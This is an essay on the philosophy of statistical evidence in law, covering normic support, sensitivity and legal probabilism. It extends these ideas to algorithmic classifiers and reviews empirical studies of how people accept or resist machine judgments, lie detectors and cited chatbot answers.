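Smith proposes that a court should find against someone only if, given the evidence, the person's innocence would need explaining. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was really grey, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps she lied, or the grey company had painted a false logo on its bus. But if 90% of the buses on the road are blue and this one was grey, no such explanation is needed. Smith's term for what the witness provides is "normic support", which evidence gives a claim when the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. A court can assess normic support, unlike sensitivity, by considering only the evidence in front of it.

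Normic support does not guarantee that a claim is probable. So many things can mislead an eyewitness that her testimony may well be wrong, even though each error would have an explanation. Smith therefore allows courts to keep a probability threshold as well. He also holds that evidence does not become base-rate evidence just because it includes a figure. He discusses an American court that held the Hertz company responsible for a yellow truck bearing its logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. If another firm owned this truck, there would presumably be an explanation for the logo.

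DNA is a harder case. Suppose the police run a profile from a crime scene through a database and it matches a man with no other known connection to the crime. If he is innocent, the match may be a pure coincidence that needs no explanation, so Smith's standard would rule out a conviction on the match alone, however small the chance of a coincidence. The sensitivity account favoured by Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, would allow one, because if the man had not committed the crime there would probably have been no match. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if such DNA evidence fails Smith's test, virtually all other trial evidence fails it too. An eyewitness, for instance, might pick out an innocent man who happens to look like the culprit. Smith replies to Di Bello in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, and Blome-Tillmann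 offers a separate counterexample in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*.

Enoch and colleagues object that even if Smith has drawn the line in the right place, it isn't obvious why courts should care about it. An innocent prisoner is no better off just because his conviction has an interesting explanation. Smith concedes that their theory is more complete than his on this point.

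### Ruling out the alternatives

In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that a criminal conviction requires knowledge of guilt, and that jurors lack it while the evidence leaves open a relevant possibility of innocence. The head count leaves open the possibility that John is one of the ten who paid. A good film rules that out. It doesn't rule out that he has an identical twin, but jurors can normally ignore that possibility. In civil cases, Moss argues, jurors must know that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable.

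On her account, someone judging a person by statistics about a group also often has a moral duty to remember that this person may be an exception. That would help explain why people object to convicting John on a head count but would happily replace an old pipe because most pipes of its age leak.

It is hard to say which possibilities are relevant. If a 1% chance that John paid is relevant, a 1% chance that the film shows somebody else might seem equally relevant. Moss can appeal to the duty to treat John as a possible exception, but a court also has duties to the people he may have wronged, and she needs to explain why the duty to John should usually prevail. Ross points out that almost all accounts of what is wrong with bare statistics treat civil and criminal cases alike, although some make an exception for evidence as strong as DNA.

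### Defending probability alone

Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, defend the view that standards of proof are best understood in terms of probability. Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further. He calls the concept of knowledge a relic of a bygone age and argues that concern with it distorts how criminal courts use statistics.

In *Truth, Knowledge, and the Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, Littlejohn calls the case for convicting on a high probability powerful before arguing against it. The argument is that a court deciding under uncertainty should choose the verdict with the best expected result. If a wrongful acquittal counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful conviction as a loss of 9, convicting John when he is 99% likely to be guilty has an expected loss of 0.09, and acquitting him has an expected loss of 0.99. Someone who would still acquit him must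 think that something else matters enough to outweigh the difference.

A defender of probability can add that real cases are seldom like the rodeo. If the organisers sue John without calling a steward as a witness or showing any film, the court may wonder why, and the missing evidence may make their claim less probable. That is sensible advice for judges, but it doesn't solve the paradox. If the head count is all the evidence there could be, a court that follows the probabilities has to find against John and then against the 999 others.

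Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism* opens with a complaint from an 1824 treatise by the lawyer Thomas Starkie, that convicting at any fixed probability means sacrificing an innocent person to punish the rest. This complaint applies to every standard short of certainty, since courts that rely on witnesses or film will also convict some innocent people. The ten ticket buyers have a more specific grievance, that nothing they did at the gate could have saved them from conviction. This is the argument from incentives seen from their side, and a defender of probability can accept it by counting the harm against the policy. The grievance seems the best reason for asking for more than a high probability. It has little force when the decision concerns a pipe, since a pipe cannot change its behaviour in response.

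### A score, a sensor and a forecast

Suppose an electricity company is looking for customers who have wired a bypass around their meters. One program flags every flat in a block where 95% of the flats have a bypass. A sensor on the supply cable compares the current entering a flat with the current its meter records. It has the same error rates as the leak detector, catching 90% of bypasses and raising a false alarm for 5% of honest customers. A second program predicts which customers will install a bypass next winter.

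| Question about a flagged customer | Block score | Cable sensor | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a causal link between the evidence and a bypass? | No | Yes, if a bypass set off the alarm | Only if it rests on something that would lead her to install one |
| Would the result probably have been different if she were honest? | No | Yes | Usually not, since she may change her mind afterwards |
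| Would a mistake call for an explanation? | No | It depends on why the sensor gives false alarms | Usually not |
| Does the evidence rule out her being an exception? | No | Perhaps | No |
| How probable is a bypass? | 95% | 27% where 2% of flats have one, 82% where 20% do | Whatever the program's track record supports |

A bypass is more probable given the block score than given the sensor's alarm, but the score fails every other test. If the company billed people on the score, their neighbours' behaviour would determine whether they were charged, and an honest customer could do nothing about it. Billing people on the forecast would be worse, because nobody has taken any electricity yet. But the company could reasonably use either to decide which flats to inspect first, as long as inspections put little burden on customers.

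The sensor's result in the third row depends on the source of its errors. If a false alarm means that a component has failed, it calls for an explanation. But some honest customers may have appliances that draw current in nearly the same pattern as a bypass. The sensor can then work perfectly and still be wrong, much as an innocent man's DNA profile can match by chance. Many trained classifiers make errors of this kind, so it is hard to say whether their outputs have normic support.

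A trained classifier will often combine the customer's address with the sensor's reading. Suppose it estimates the probability of a bypass correctly and the company bills everyone whose probability is above 50%. The odds of a bypass start at 1 to 4 in an ordinary district, where 20% of flats have one, and at 19 to 1 in the block. An alarm multiplies the odds by 18, and silence multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

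| | Ordinary district | The block |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bypass after an alarm | 82% | 99.7% |
| Probability of a bypass after silence | 3% | 67% |
| Honest customers who receive a bill | 5% | 100% |
| Customers the program classifies correctly | 94% | 95% |

The classifier works like a reading of a trace in the ordinary district, because an honest customer will probably not be billed, but like a group score in the block, because the probability stays above 50% even when the sensor is silent. A mixed classifier's conclusion can therefore be sensitive for one person and not for another, although the program and its overall accuracy hardly change. The company can find the problem by checking, block by block, how often the program flags customers known to be honest. It could then bill people only when the sensor has raised an alarm.

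Renée Jorgensen applies a similar idea to crime-prediction software in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022). She thinks statistical prediction is compatible with treating people as individuals only if they can anticipate which facts will count against them and can choose to avoid them. She objects to predictions based on characteristics people did not choose. A customer can avoid wiring round her meter much more easily than she can avoid having dishonest neighbours. But Jorgensen's condition also requires people to know what the program responds to, and even the developers of some trained classifiers could not tell them.

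### Believing a machine that nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He calls a process opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. Someone who later learns those steps overcomes the opacity. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given their nature. For example, no amount of training will enable a human being to check billions of calculations.

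Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that nobody needs to ask for more than a high probability if the process behind a conclusion is reliable. They were defending computational reliabilism for simulations, and Durán later extended it to algorithms in general. They listed four sources of evidence for reliability: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and matches the world, tests of whether different models agree, the history of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

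Believing a machine because of its track record is different from convicting John on the head count, even though a track record is also a statistic. The machine's record only supports trusting the sensor's alarm, which is separate evidence about this flat. The alarm would probably not have sounded if the customer were honest, whereas the record would be the same whatever happened there. Thomson makes the same point about witnesses, that statistics can indicate how much confidence to place in the link between what a witness reports and what happened, without replacing the report.

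The better objection is that a record made on past cases may not apply to this one. Suppose the company tests a sensor on 900 modern flats and 100 flats with old storage heaters, which draw most of their current at night. It is right about 98% of the modern flats and 60% of the older ones, so overall it is right about 942 out of 1,000, or 94%. For a customer with storage heaters, the useful figure is 60%. But she may also live on the top floor and own a pottery kiln, and each added detail leaves fewer past cases to compare with hers, and eventually none. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Enoch and colleagues set it aside in their argument because it affects a witness's reliability as much as a bus company's market share.

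This problem is harder to deal with when the machine is opaque. A lawyer can ask a witness how far away she was and whether it was dark. An engineer who could follow how the sensor reached its result might notice that it had classified a storage heater as a bypass. If nobody can follow the inference, the error will come to light only if the tests happened to include enough flats with storage heaters. A customer can therefore reasonably ask for results from homes like hers, even if she accepts that nobody will be able to explain her particular alarm. If the company has good results from such homes, it is harder to see what an explanation would add to the case for believing the alarm, though it might still help her contest it.

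### Is the machine a witness or an instrument?

The customer's demands also depend on whether the machine's conclusion is more like a witness's word or a thermometer's reading. Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a person who tells someone something offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. Thomson had a similar idea about giving one's word. On this view, even a program that produces fluent sentences cannot testify unless it can take responsibility for them. In 2012, Sanford Goldberg similarly distinguished relying on other people from relying on devices such as clocks, which have no beliefs to justify. A hearer who takes a speaker's word depends on the speaker's reasons for her belief, which can be good or bad.

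But a chatbot's answer is not quite like a thermometer reading either, because the reader has to understand a sentence and decide whether it is true, rather than interpret a sign. Ori Freiman (2023) therefore rejects both categories for conversational systems and proposes a third, "technology-based beliefs", in which the source is not human but its output still counts as a claim in ordinary language.

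Whether a chatbot is classed as a witness or an instrument matters because philosophers commonly set different conditions for trusting people and devices. Many hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason to doubt her, and may ask for her reasons and blame her if she was careless. With an unfamiliar instrument, it makes more sense to ask first about its calibration, its error rates and the conditions in which it works. Someone who treats a chatbot as a witness may give it the benefit of the doubt without the assurance a human speaker provides. If they treat it as an instrument, they have no reason to take the explanation it prints beside its answer as a sincere account of its reasons, because the explanation is another output that needs its own track record.

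Even on the instrument view, the electricity customer usually depends on some human testimony. An engineer has to state that the sensor catches 90% of bypasses, and the customer can ask the engineer how she knows, which flats she tested and whether any had storage heaters.

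## Do people judge a machine's inference more strictly than a person's?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid the judgments of machines (*Algorithm aversion*, 2015), while Logg, Minson and Moore found that people prefer them (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019). Both findings can be true because the participants were in different situations.

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) reports that people in the 2015 research avoided an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperformed human judgment. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people in the 2019 research were more likely to follow the same advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, although they knew little about how the algorithm worked. The tasks in the 2019 research were estimates and forecasts, and participants had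 not first seen the algorithm fail. Someone may well trust a new weather app over a neighbour's opinion at first, but after one wrong forecast she may go back to the neighbour, even though the neighbour is wrong more often.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 meta-analysis in which Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies to find out when people prefer AI and when they prefer a human. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and did not think the decision needed to be tailored to them as individuals. If either condition was missing, they preferred a human, by about half a standard deviation. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separates people who only rate advice from those who must choose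 whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions.

These studies compare sources of advice rather than inference with observation. Niedermeier and colleagues came closer to combining the two comparisons in 1999, when they replaced the Blue Bus witness with a computer program and found no sign that people held the program to a stricter standard. But few people at that time had experience of a program that judged anyone.

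### What people expect of a computer judge

People might judge a machine more strictly if they believed it convicts too easily. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six experiments that looked for this belief in 2,664 American adults. In the first four, participants read a short version of the Blue Bus case and predicted whether a judge would convict the company. The judge was either a human or an autonomous computer, and the evidence was either the company's share of the buses or witness testimony.

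Participants thought the computer was more likely to convict than the human judge, whichever kind of evidence was used. In the second experiment, the average prediction on a seven-point scale was 5.3 for the computer and 4.6 for the human judge. A third group rated their own likelihood of convicting at 4.4 on average, which was not reliably different from the prediction for the human judge. The gap between computer and human remained when the experimenters raised the strength of the evidence from 85% to 98%.

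English and colleagues had also expected people to think that a computer would treat all percentages alike, whether they described the traffic or a witness's accuracy. In the first four experiments, participants instead thought that both the human judge and the computer would give more weight to witnesses. The fifth experiment, which used a taxi instead of a bus and had no illustrations, produced the predicted result. Participants expected the human judge to prefer the witness by about half a point, and the computer to make no distinction.

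The sixth experiment showed that the pictures caused the change. People who saw a cartoon of the computer judge expected it to favor witness evidence over base-rate evidence, and people who read only text did not. The researchers suspect that the cartoon made participants think of a story character with a humanlike mind. The belief that computers ignore the difference between the two kinds of evidence therefore seems to depend on how people imagine the computer. The belief that computers convict more readily appeared in all six experiments.

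English and colleagues suggest that people think a machine cannot feel doubt and so does not hesitate. In one version of the fifth experiment, the judge had to decide whether to punish the taxi company for running a woman over. In the other, the judge had to decide whether to reward it for rushing an injured woman to hospital. Participants expected the computer to act on the evidence more readily than the human in both cases, by 0.88 points for punishment and 0.50 for reward. Running a woman over is more extreme than driving her to hospital, which may account for some of the gap between the two figures.

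These are all predictions about what a machine would do, and the experimenters did not ask whether participants would accept the computer's verdict. Still, someone who believed that a computer convicts at a lower probability of guilt because it has no doubts would have a reason to discount its verdict. Suppose the probability of guilt in a court's cases is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A human judge who convicts only above 90% will be right in about 95% of her convictions, while a computer that convicts above 60% will be right in about 80%. But somebody chose the computer's threshold, so a sceptic can ask what it is instead of guessing it from the computer's lack of doubt.

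### Overruling a lie detector

Lie detection is a closer test of acceptance, because the program labels a person a liar when no witness or document contradicts what the person said. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 written statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some participants described their own plans, while others pretended that a stranger's plan was theirs. A program trained on the kinds of words people used correctly classified 69% of the statements held back for testing.

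The researchers then asked 586 people to judge the same statements by moving a slider between "truthful" and "deceptive". People who saw only the statement were right 50% of the time. People who started from the program's answer, and could move the slider as far as they liked, were right 51% of the time. They agreed with the program on 47% of the statements, the same rate as people who had never seen its answer, so by that measure they did not rely on the program.

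A third group could move the slider only ten points either way, and scored 67%. They did nearly as well as the program because the limit prevented them from reversing most of its answers. People who could move the slider freely caught 25% of lies, compared with the program's 76%, and cleared 76% of truthful statements, compared with its 60%. They were no better when the program was unsure, even though a human reviewer might have helped most in those cases.

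Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment, so they would have earned more by deferring to the program. But the instructions described it only as an artificial intelligence trained on some statements and didn't give its accuracy. People who don't know how accurate a program is have little reason to prefer its answers to their own, unless they know how poor their own answers are, and most people don't know that. Kleinberg and Verschuere cite meta-analyses in which people trying to spot lies did no better than chance.

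### Judges who asked for the prediction

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 2,040 participants to each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans, and let some of them choose whether to consult a lie-detection program. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's author money. Those who might see a prediction also knew that the program outperformed people on average.

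| Situation | Judges who accused the author |
|---|---|
| No program available | 19% |
| Every judge saw the prediction | 30% |
| Judges could buy the prediction for 5 pence | 32% |
| Judges who bought it, when it said "lie" | 85% |
| Judges who saw it without asking, when it said "lie" | 40% |

Only about a third of the judges who could buy the prediction did so, but those who bought it nearly always followed it. To check whether the buyers simply enjoyed accusing others, the researchers offered the prediction to another group, then told those who tried to buy it that it was unavailable and refunded their money. These judges accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% among those who had not tried to buy it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enjoyment of accusing others therefore explains little of the 85%.

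The judges who would not have asked for the prediction seem to have ignored it when they received it anyway. If a third of the judges who had no choice behaved like the buyers, the overall figures imply that the rest accused about 20% of the authors whom the program labelled liars and about 16% of those it cleared. Von Schenk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a simpler calculation. The average of 40% therefore combines one group that deferred to the program with another that ignored it.

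People were more likely to buy the prediction if they thought the program was better than the average person or themselves, or unlikely to make false accusations. How guilty they would feel about accusing someone wrongly made no difference. The researchers suggest that a program may let accusers shift some of the responsibility to it, but the buyers' beliefs indicate that many also wanted to be right.

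### Does a confident accusation persuade anyone?

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people each read ten statements about events such as a car accident or a stay in hospital, half of them deceptive. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, given with one of five levels of confidence. The researchers told participants that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and participants then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

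When the AI called a statement deceptive, people moved the judgement towards "truthful" by an average of 19 points on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement truthful, they moved the judgement towards "deceptive" by only 5 points (d = 0.55, a medium-sized difference). People stayed only slightly closer to an AI that was right nine times in ten than to one that was barely better than chance. They moved the accurate AI's "deceptive" judgements 17 points towards "truthful" and the inaccurate AI's 22 points (d = 0.13).

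The paper's title refers to its finding that people departed further from the AI when it was more confident, especially when it accused someone. The interaction between confidence and type of verdict was large (η² = 0.14, where η² is roughly the share of variation that a factor accounts for), but part of it may come from how the researchers measured departures. A participant who always halves the AI's score would answer 5 when the AI gives an accusation a strength of 10, and 20 when it gives 40. Her departure would grow from 5 points to 20, even though she treated both verdicts alike and agreed with both accusations.

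Loconte and colleagues also analysed how far people departed from the AI's judgements, ignoring direction. On this measure, people did not move further from the accurate AI as its confidence rose. They did move further from the inaccurate one when it was very confident, which is sensible because it was wrong almost half the time. When the researchers combined the two AIs, departures from accusations still grew with confidence. The evidence that people resist accusations is therefore stronger than the evidence that confidence itself puts them off. A three-way interaction suggested that confidence worked differently for the accurate and inaccurate AIs, but it disappeared when the researchers restored 120 participants they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

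It is also unclear whether people should have paid attention to the confidence levels, because the experimenters assigned them at random. A high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be correct than a low-confidence one, though participants had no way of knowing this. Someone who ignored the confidence levels and followed the accurate AI's verdicts would have been right about 89% of the time.

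People lost much of the benefit of the accurate AI's advice. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen lie would be rated more deceptive than a randomly chosen true statement. It was 0.90 for the accurate AI alone and 0.76 for the people it advised. It was 0.54 for the inaccurate AI alone and 0.57 for the people it advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

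Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is overconfidence. People who thought themselves better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its judgments (a correlation of 0.34). Even the group with the accurate AI averaged almost 6 on a ten-point scale where 10 meant "my performance is better". The second explanation draws on the psychologist Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. A machine's bare accusation may not be enough to overcome that assumption, particularly because a false accusation harms the person accused.

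### When it makes sense to ignore the accusation

If the second explanation is right, ignoring the machine can be reasonable. Someone who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed lie should accept an accusation only when the chance that it is correct is above 67%. The table gives the probability that an accused person is lying, first when half of all statements are lies, as in the experiments, and then when only one in 20 is. The figures for the two fictitious AIs assume that they are equally accurate on lies and truths.

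| Program | Likelihood ratio of an accusation | Probability of a lie, if half are lies | Probability of a lie, if 1 in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere | 1.9 | 66% | 9% |
| Von Schenk and colleagues | 1.7 | 63% | 8% |
| Loconte and colleagues, inaccurate AI | 1.2 | 54% | 6% |
| Loconte and colleagues, accurate AI | 8.1 | 89% | 30% |

With the first three programs, anyone who thought a false accusation twice as bad as a missed lie would have been right to accuse nobody. Ignoring the accurate AI is harder to defend, because in an experiment where half of the statements were lies, it makes sense only for someone who thinks a false accusation more than eight times as bad as a missed lie. Participants were told nothing about any consequences for the people who wrote the statements, and they could use a slider to express a suspicion without committing themselves to it.

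People's greater willingness to follow a "truthful" verdict is also partly justified. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, the program was right about 73% of the statements it cleared, compared with 63% of those it called lies. The judges did not have those figures, so they were relying on habit. As the last column shows, where lies are rare, even an accurate detector accuses mostly honest people, so someone who distrusts accusations will usually be right. The participants may have applied this rule from daily life to an experiment where half of the writers were lying.

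None of the three lie-detection experiments included a human expert who made the same accusations. They show that people resist accusations from a machine, but people might resist a psychologist's accusations just as much. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, judges who never saw the program's answers also called most of the lies true.

### Giving up money to a machine that predicted nothing

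*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) found that some people acted as though a machine could predict them, without evidence that it could. The study used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has already predicted her choice. Box B contains the $3 only if the AI predicted that she would take Box B alone, and her choice now cannot change what is in it.

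Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking one. In the first study, 41% of participants still took only Box B when told that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger second study, 42% to 45% took only Box B with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Across the two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the certain dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The AI was fictional. In the first study, its "prediction" was always that the participant would take only Box B, so those who did received $3 instead of the $4 they would have got by taking both.

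Some philosophers hold that taking one box can be rational, because the choice is evidence of what a good predictor has already put in the box. On that view it matters how good the predictor is. If it is right with probability *a*, the expected winnings are

Box B only: 3*a*

both boxes: *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 4 = 4 − 3*a*

Taking only Box B is better when 3*a* > 4 − 3*a*, so *a* must be above two thirds. Participants in the second study thought, on average, that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which is well above chance for a machine they knew nothing about but still too low to justify giving up the dollar. Those who took one box did not rate the AI as reliably more accurate than those who took both, so belief in its accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado suggest that people who took one box were also more inclined to do whatever they expected themselves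 to do. They scored higher on AI literacy too, so ignorance of AI does not explain the result either.

In a fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw after each whether the AI had been right. For one group, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. Seeing the AI fail made people less deferential, as research on algorithm aversion would suggest. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds, but was still 31% in the last round, twice the share among people facing a random generator in the second study.

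The study also shows a weakness in track records. Over the five rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% across both groups because people changed their behaviour to fit its prediction, which was the same every time. Someone who saw only the record would conclude that the AI was improving. A track record is better evidence for trusting a lie detector, whose verdict doesn't change whether a statement was a lie, than for trusting a machine that predicts the behaviour of people who know about the prediction.

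In a third study, Naito and Shirado compared an AI with a person, using imaginary situations. In one, participants imagined that a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would attend interviews elsewhere. Participants then had to choose whether to accept another company's invitation. Across three such situations, people gave up the extra opportunity 11% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 37% when a human expert had. People deferred to both, but somewhat more to the human (odds ratio 1.67). This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a stricter attitude to machines, although the answers had no real consequences.

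### Who should make the decision?

Surveys ask the broader question of whether a machine should make the decision at all. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and about 1,500 in mid-2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The questions covered seven decisions, including detecting fake news, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis and releasing a prisoner.

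| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by AI is "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human and an AI should both be involved | 72.1% | 66.7% |
| An AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Acceptance fell in most of the seven cases. It was lowest in both years for releasing prisoners, ending a patient's therapy and choosing job applicants, and much higher for detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums. People with university degrees hardly changed their minds, while people with less education became more critical.

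The survey does not show that ChatGPT caused the change, because much else happened in those 17 months. Its results are also from 2023, and the systems people use have changed a great deal since. The questions did not specify how accurate the AI or a human would be. Someone who wants a human to decide about prisoners may be judging the machine's inference, because they think the AI would make more mistakes. Or they may want a person who can hear an appeal and answer for the decision, which is not a judgment about the inference.

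In both years, at least about two thirds of people wanted humans and AI to work together. Kleinberg and Verschuere tested a version in which a person sees the program's answer and can overrule it, and the resulting judgments were no better than guessing. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that combining humans and AI tends to improve results where people outperform the machine and worsen them where the machine outperforms people. If so, people will want human oversight in some of the cases where it reduces accuracy most.

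### Accusation, cost and choice

In these experiments, the best predictor of whether people rejected a machine's verdict was whether the machine accused somebody. People accepted most "truthful" verdicts but resisted accusations, even when the same program produced both. Zamir and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when no machine was involved. People were less reluctant to rely on inferred evidence to confer a benefit than to impose liability. Much of the apparent distrust of machines may therefore be caution about harming someone based on an inference, whoever made it.

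The seriousness of the outcome is a less reliable guide. In the Swiss survey, people objected most to AI in decisions with grave consequences. But when English and colleagues changed the victim of the accident from a dog to a woman, participants' expectations of either judge stayed the same. Detecting fake news was among the uses of AI that Swiss respondents accepted most, even though a program that does this also accuses somebody of saying something false. They may have seen the detection as judging a post rather than its author.

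People's willingness to accept a machine's judgment also depends on the task. English and colleagues cite research in which people took financial advice from a computer about as willingly as from a person, but much preferred a human adviser on dating. They also cite findings that patients expect a medical computer to overlook what is unusual about them. Both fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion that people want a human when they think a decision should take account of them as individuals. Someone accused of lying has an obvious reason to want to be judged as an individual.

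Telling people that a machine was accurate only slightly affected how far they followed it, but people who asked for its prediction relied on it very heavily. Outside the laboratory, the users of lie detectors are likely to be people who chose to have one. Von Schenk and colleagues mention negotiations, insurance claims and border control as possible uses. An insurer that buys such a program probably resembles the judges who paid 5 pence for a prediction more than the judges who ignored it. If one claimant in 20 is lying and the insurer follows a program like theirs, 11 of every 12 people it accuses will be telling the truth.

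## Does showing the evidence behind a machine's conclusion change whether people accept it?

Showing evidence often makes people more willing to accept a machine's conclusion without helping them tell right conclusions from wrong ones. In a large American experiment, links made people trust an AI's answers more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as real ones. But in another experiment, where most people opened the evidence itself, they used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones.

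A system can show people its sources, reasoning, confidence or track record. Any of these might lead people to accept more of its conclusions overall, but this is an improvement only if they accept more of the correct ones without also accepting more of the incorrect ones.

### Accepting more without knowing more

Suppose a museum tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about local history, and 500 of its answers are true. Without links, visitors accept 300 of the true answers and 200 of the false ones. They make 600 right decisions, because they also reject the other 300 false answers. The museum then adds a link to every answer, and visitors accept 100 more true answers and 100 more false ones, so they still make 600 right decisions.

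Suppose instead that visitors open the link and accept an answer only if the linked page supports it. The pages support 90% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones.

| What visitors do | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read answers without links | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 600 of 1,000 |
| See links but open none | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 600 of 1,000 |
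| Open the links for one answer in ten | 405 of 500 | 280 of 500 | 625 of 1,000 |
| Open the links for every answer | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 850 of 1,000 |

True and false answers all have a link, so the presence of a link has a likelihood ratio of 1. The content of the linked page has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. A visible source can therefore serve as evidence for people who read it, but for people who don't, it may only be a sign that evidence exists.

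The difference is harder to notice when the chatbot is usually right. If 800 of the 1,000 answers are true and links that visitors don't open raise acceptance by 20 percentage points, visitors accept 160 more true answers and 40 more false ones, so they make 120 more correct decisions. But the museum could have had the same result by telling visitors to be less sceptical. Visitors would also be worse off if believing a false answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

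### Links that few people open

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

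Links raised both trust and willingness to share. Participants who received links saw real ones with some answers and broken or invented ones with others, but the kind of link made no difference to either rating. Links had a larger effect among people without a university degree and among people who had never worked in the technology industry. They reliably raised trust on only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI.

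Li and Aral did not vary whether the answers were true, and someone who believed a true answer with a broken link was not mistaken about the answer. The experiment shows that people's trust did not depend on the quality of the links. If that also holds for false answers, links would raise acceptance as they do in the second row of the museum's table.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Replies came with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were relevant web pages. For others, they were pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but one raised it about as much as five. People might have trusted replies with five citations more if they had been weighing the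 citations as evidence.

The citations appeared as small numerals, and participants had to move the mouse over one to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. The researchers found the relevant pages by running a Google search after ChatGPT had written its reply, so the reply was not based on them. Such a page could still confirm an answer for a participant who read it.

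People rated answers with random citations lower than answers with relevant ones. Since the citation numbers looked the same in both, the difference probably came from participants who checked the sources. About 42% of those who received citations looked at one at least once, and someone who found one irrelevant citation might well have distrusted later answers too.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. The only direct comparison uses random citations that people checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. A random citation therefore seems to stop raising trust once somebody checks it, although people may also have checked the answers they already doubted.

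It is often sensible to trust a footnote without following it, because an encyclopedia writer who invents a source risks her reputation, and an editor may catch her before publication. Readers may have carried this habit over to chatbots, which can cite a source without anyone having checked that it supports the answer.

### When people open the evidence

Links to sources can help even if most people don't click on them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people followed fewer wrong answers when a language model listed its sources, although they clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time. But Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were accurate, and a respectable name beside an answer is a useful sign if somebody has done that.

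Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach. They asked 208 native English speakers, recruited online, to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites, half of which the model had judged correctly. Participants saw the claim, the verdict, and a percentage for the model's certainty, which was high for half of the correct verdicts and half of the incorrect ones. They could click to reveal the two passages the model had used, without leaving the page. They then had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

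One group also read an explanation of why the model had reached its verdict, and another read an explanation of what made it more or less certain. A third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| Correct verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
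| Incorrect verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened both passages for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

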